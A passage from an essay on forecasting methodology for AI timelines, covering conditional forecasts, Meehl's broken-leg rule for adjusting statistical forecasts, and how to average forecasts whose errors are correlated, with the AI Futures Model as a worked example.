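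These questions would suit AI forecasters, which can easily consider hundreds of combinations of conditions. Companies such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen already offer conditional forecasts. But according to Alexander, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones and seemed not to fully understand the concept. Experts he spoke to think AI is still behind top superforecasters on such questions and expect gradual improvement. The institute is working on a new benchmark, with results due in a few months.

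Questions about what a decision would cause are harder still, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way. The institute's researchers are using *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again. Doing well there would show that a system understands the difference between the two kinds of question, but not that it can predict what Congress will do.

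### Adjusting only for a broken leg

Someone with no probabilities for a set of decisions can start from the trend and change it only when a particular decision clearly calls for it. The standard example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared expert judgement with statistical formulas in the 1950s. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg, any sensible person would disregard the formula.

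Meehl argued that very little evidence is this good. A doctor can confirm a broken leg with near certainty, it almost always keeps people at home, and the prediction needs no theory of the professor's personality. Broken legs are also too rare for the formula to have included them. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust reviewed studies of experts who could override a formula, and concluded that the experts found too many exceptions.

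Companies provide much more data on combining statistical forecasts with human judgment. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies where staff could change the software's statistical forecast. In three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction.

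The difference in size probably arises because staff make large changes when they know something specific, such as a coming promotion, and small ones when they just feel that the figure looks off. The lesson about size probably carries over to AI, but the lesson about direction may not, since sales staff tend to be optimistic about their products, whereas most AI forecasts since 2022 have been too low.

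Cotra's assumption that algorithmic progress would slow and the AI Digest respondents' guess that developers would hide high hacking scores would both fail Meehl's test, because neither was based on evidence of an actual decision.

The November rule on remote access to chips comes much closer to justifying an adjustment to a forecast of a Chinese developer's compute. It has a date, a threshold and a direct effect, and lawyers can work out which data centres it covers. But the forecaster could still count the same thing twice, because the United States has been tightening its chip controls since October 2022 and the trend in Chinese compute since then already reflects some of that tightening. She should adjust only for the loss of rented capacity, which is new. For a forecast about American developers, President Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" would not justify any adjustment, because nobody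 yet knows how it will affect spending or research.

A drawback of this procedure is that strong evidence often arrives late, as it did for the break in OpenAI's pretraining loss. The delay matters less for compute, because contracts and building permits appear before the chips do.

Meehl's test is too strict for adjustments that correct a known fault in the method. The team's earlier model gave a median date of December 2028 for its superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. Lifland moved his own median to 2030 because he expected the model to have faults he hadn't found, and he now thinks 2030 looks closer to right. But he is comparing two forecasts of an event that hasn't happened, so we don't yet know whether the adjustment made his forecast more accurate.

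### Averaging forecasts

Forecasters can also make a trend forecast and an actor-centred forecast independently and average them. This often works well because the errors partly cancel. In the M4 competition of 2018, which tested forecasting methods on 100,000 data series, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. Armstrong, the advocate of role-playing, found that averaging reduced errors by about 12% across 30 comparisons.

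When combining forecasts of dates, it is better to average the probabilities for each year than to average the median years. If one method puts AGI around 2028 and another around 2040, the average of the medians is 2034, a year that may be unlikely under both methods. Averaging the probabilities keeps both possibilities and shows how much the forecasts differ.

John Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights for two unbiased forecasts in 1969. If the typical errors are σ₁ and σ₂ and the correlation between them is ρ, the weight on the first forecast should be

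w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

Suppose a trend forecast typically misses by one year and an actor-centred forecast by two. If their errors are uncorrelated, the trend forecast should get 80% of the weight and the actor-centred forecast 20%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the trend forecast should get all the weight, because adding the actor-centred forecast no longer improves accuracy.

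The formula requires a track record from which to estimate the errors, and AI timelines have none. Even with a record, estimated weights are often so unreliable that a plain average does better, as Robert Clemen found when he reviewed about 200 studies in 1989. Equal weights are therefore a sensible default. The AI Futures forecast instead uses weights chosen by judgement, with more weight on coding uplift because its threshold is clearer and its growth looks closer to exponential.

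Averaging forecasts doesn't help when they all have the same error. If n equally good forecasts have errors with correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is that of a single forecast multiplied by √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). Averaging four forecasts halves the error if their errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only 8% if the correlation is 0.8. At that correlation, no number of forecasts can reduce the error by more than 11%.

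The three anchors of the AI Futures Model probably share errors. All three gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, and the pace multiplier from grading *AI 2027* gave a similar one. He takes this agreement as some reason for more confidence. But he chose the inputs for all three anchors, which feed into one model with one forecast of compute growth, and he was also the lead author of *AI 2027*. If investors stop paying for larger data centres, all four dates will be wrong in the same direction. The model's developers acknowledge that they may have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they tried to avoid looking at the results first.

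Human and AI forecasters may also share errors. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI seems to have solved one in September, and averaging those forecasts would still have given a low probability. A forecaster gains more from adding a method that could be wrong for different reasons than from collecting more forecasts of the same kind. For example, a forecaster who extrapolates time horizons could also analyze lenders' decisions.

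She also has to check that the forecasts treat government intervention the same way. LEAP's panellists were asked when AGI will exist, so their answers presumably allow for the chance that governments will intervene, whereas the AI Futures forecasts exclude it. Before averaging the two, she should adjust the AI Futures figure for a possible slowdown, as in the step from Halstead's 60% to 54%, and make sure that both groups are predicting the same milestone.
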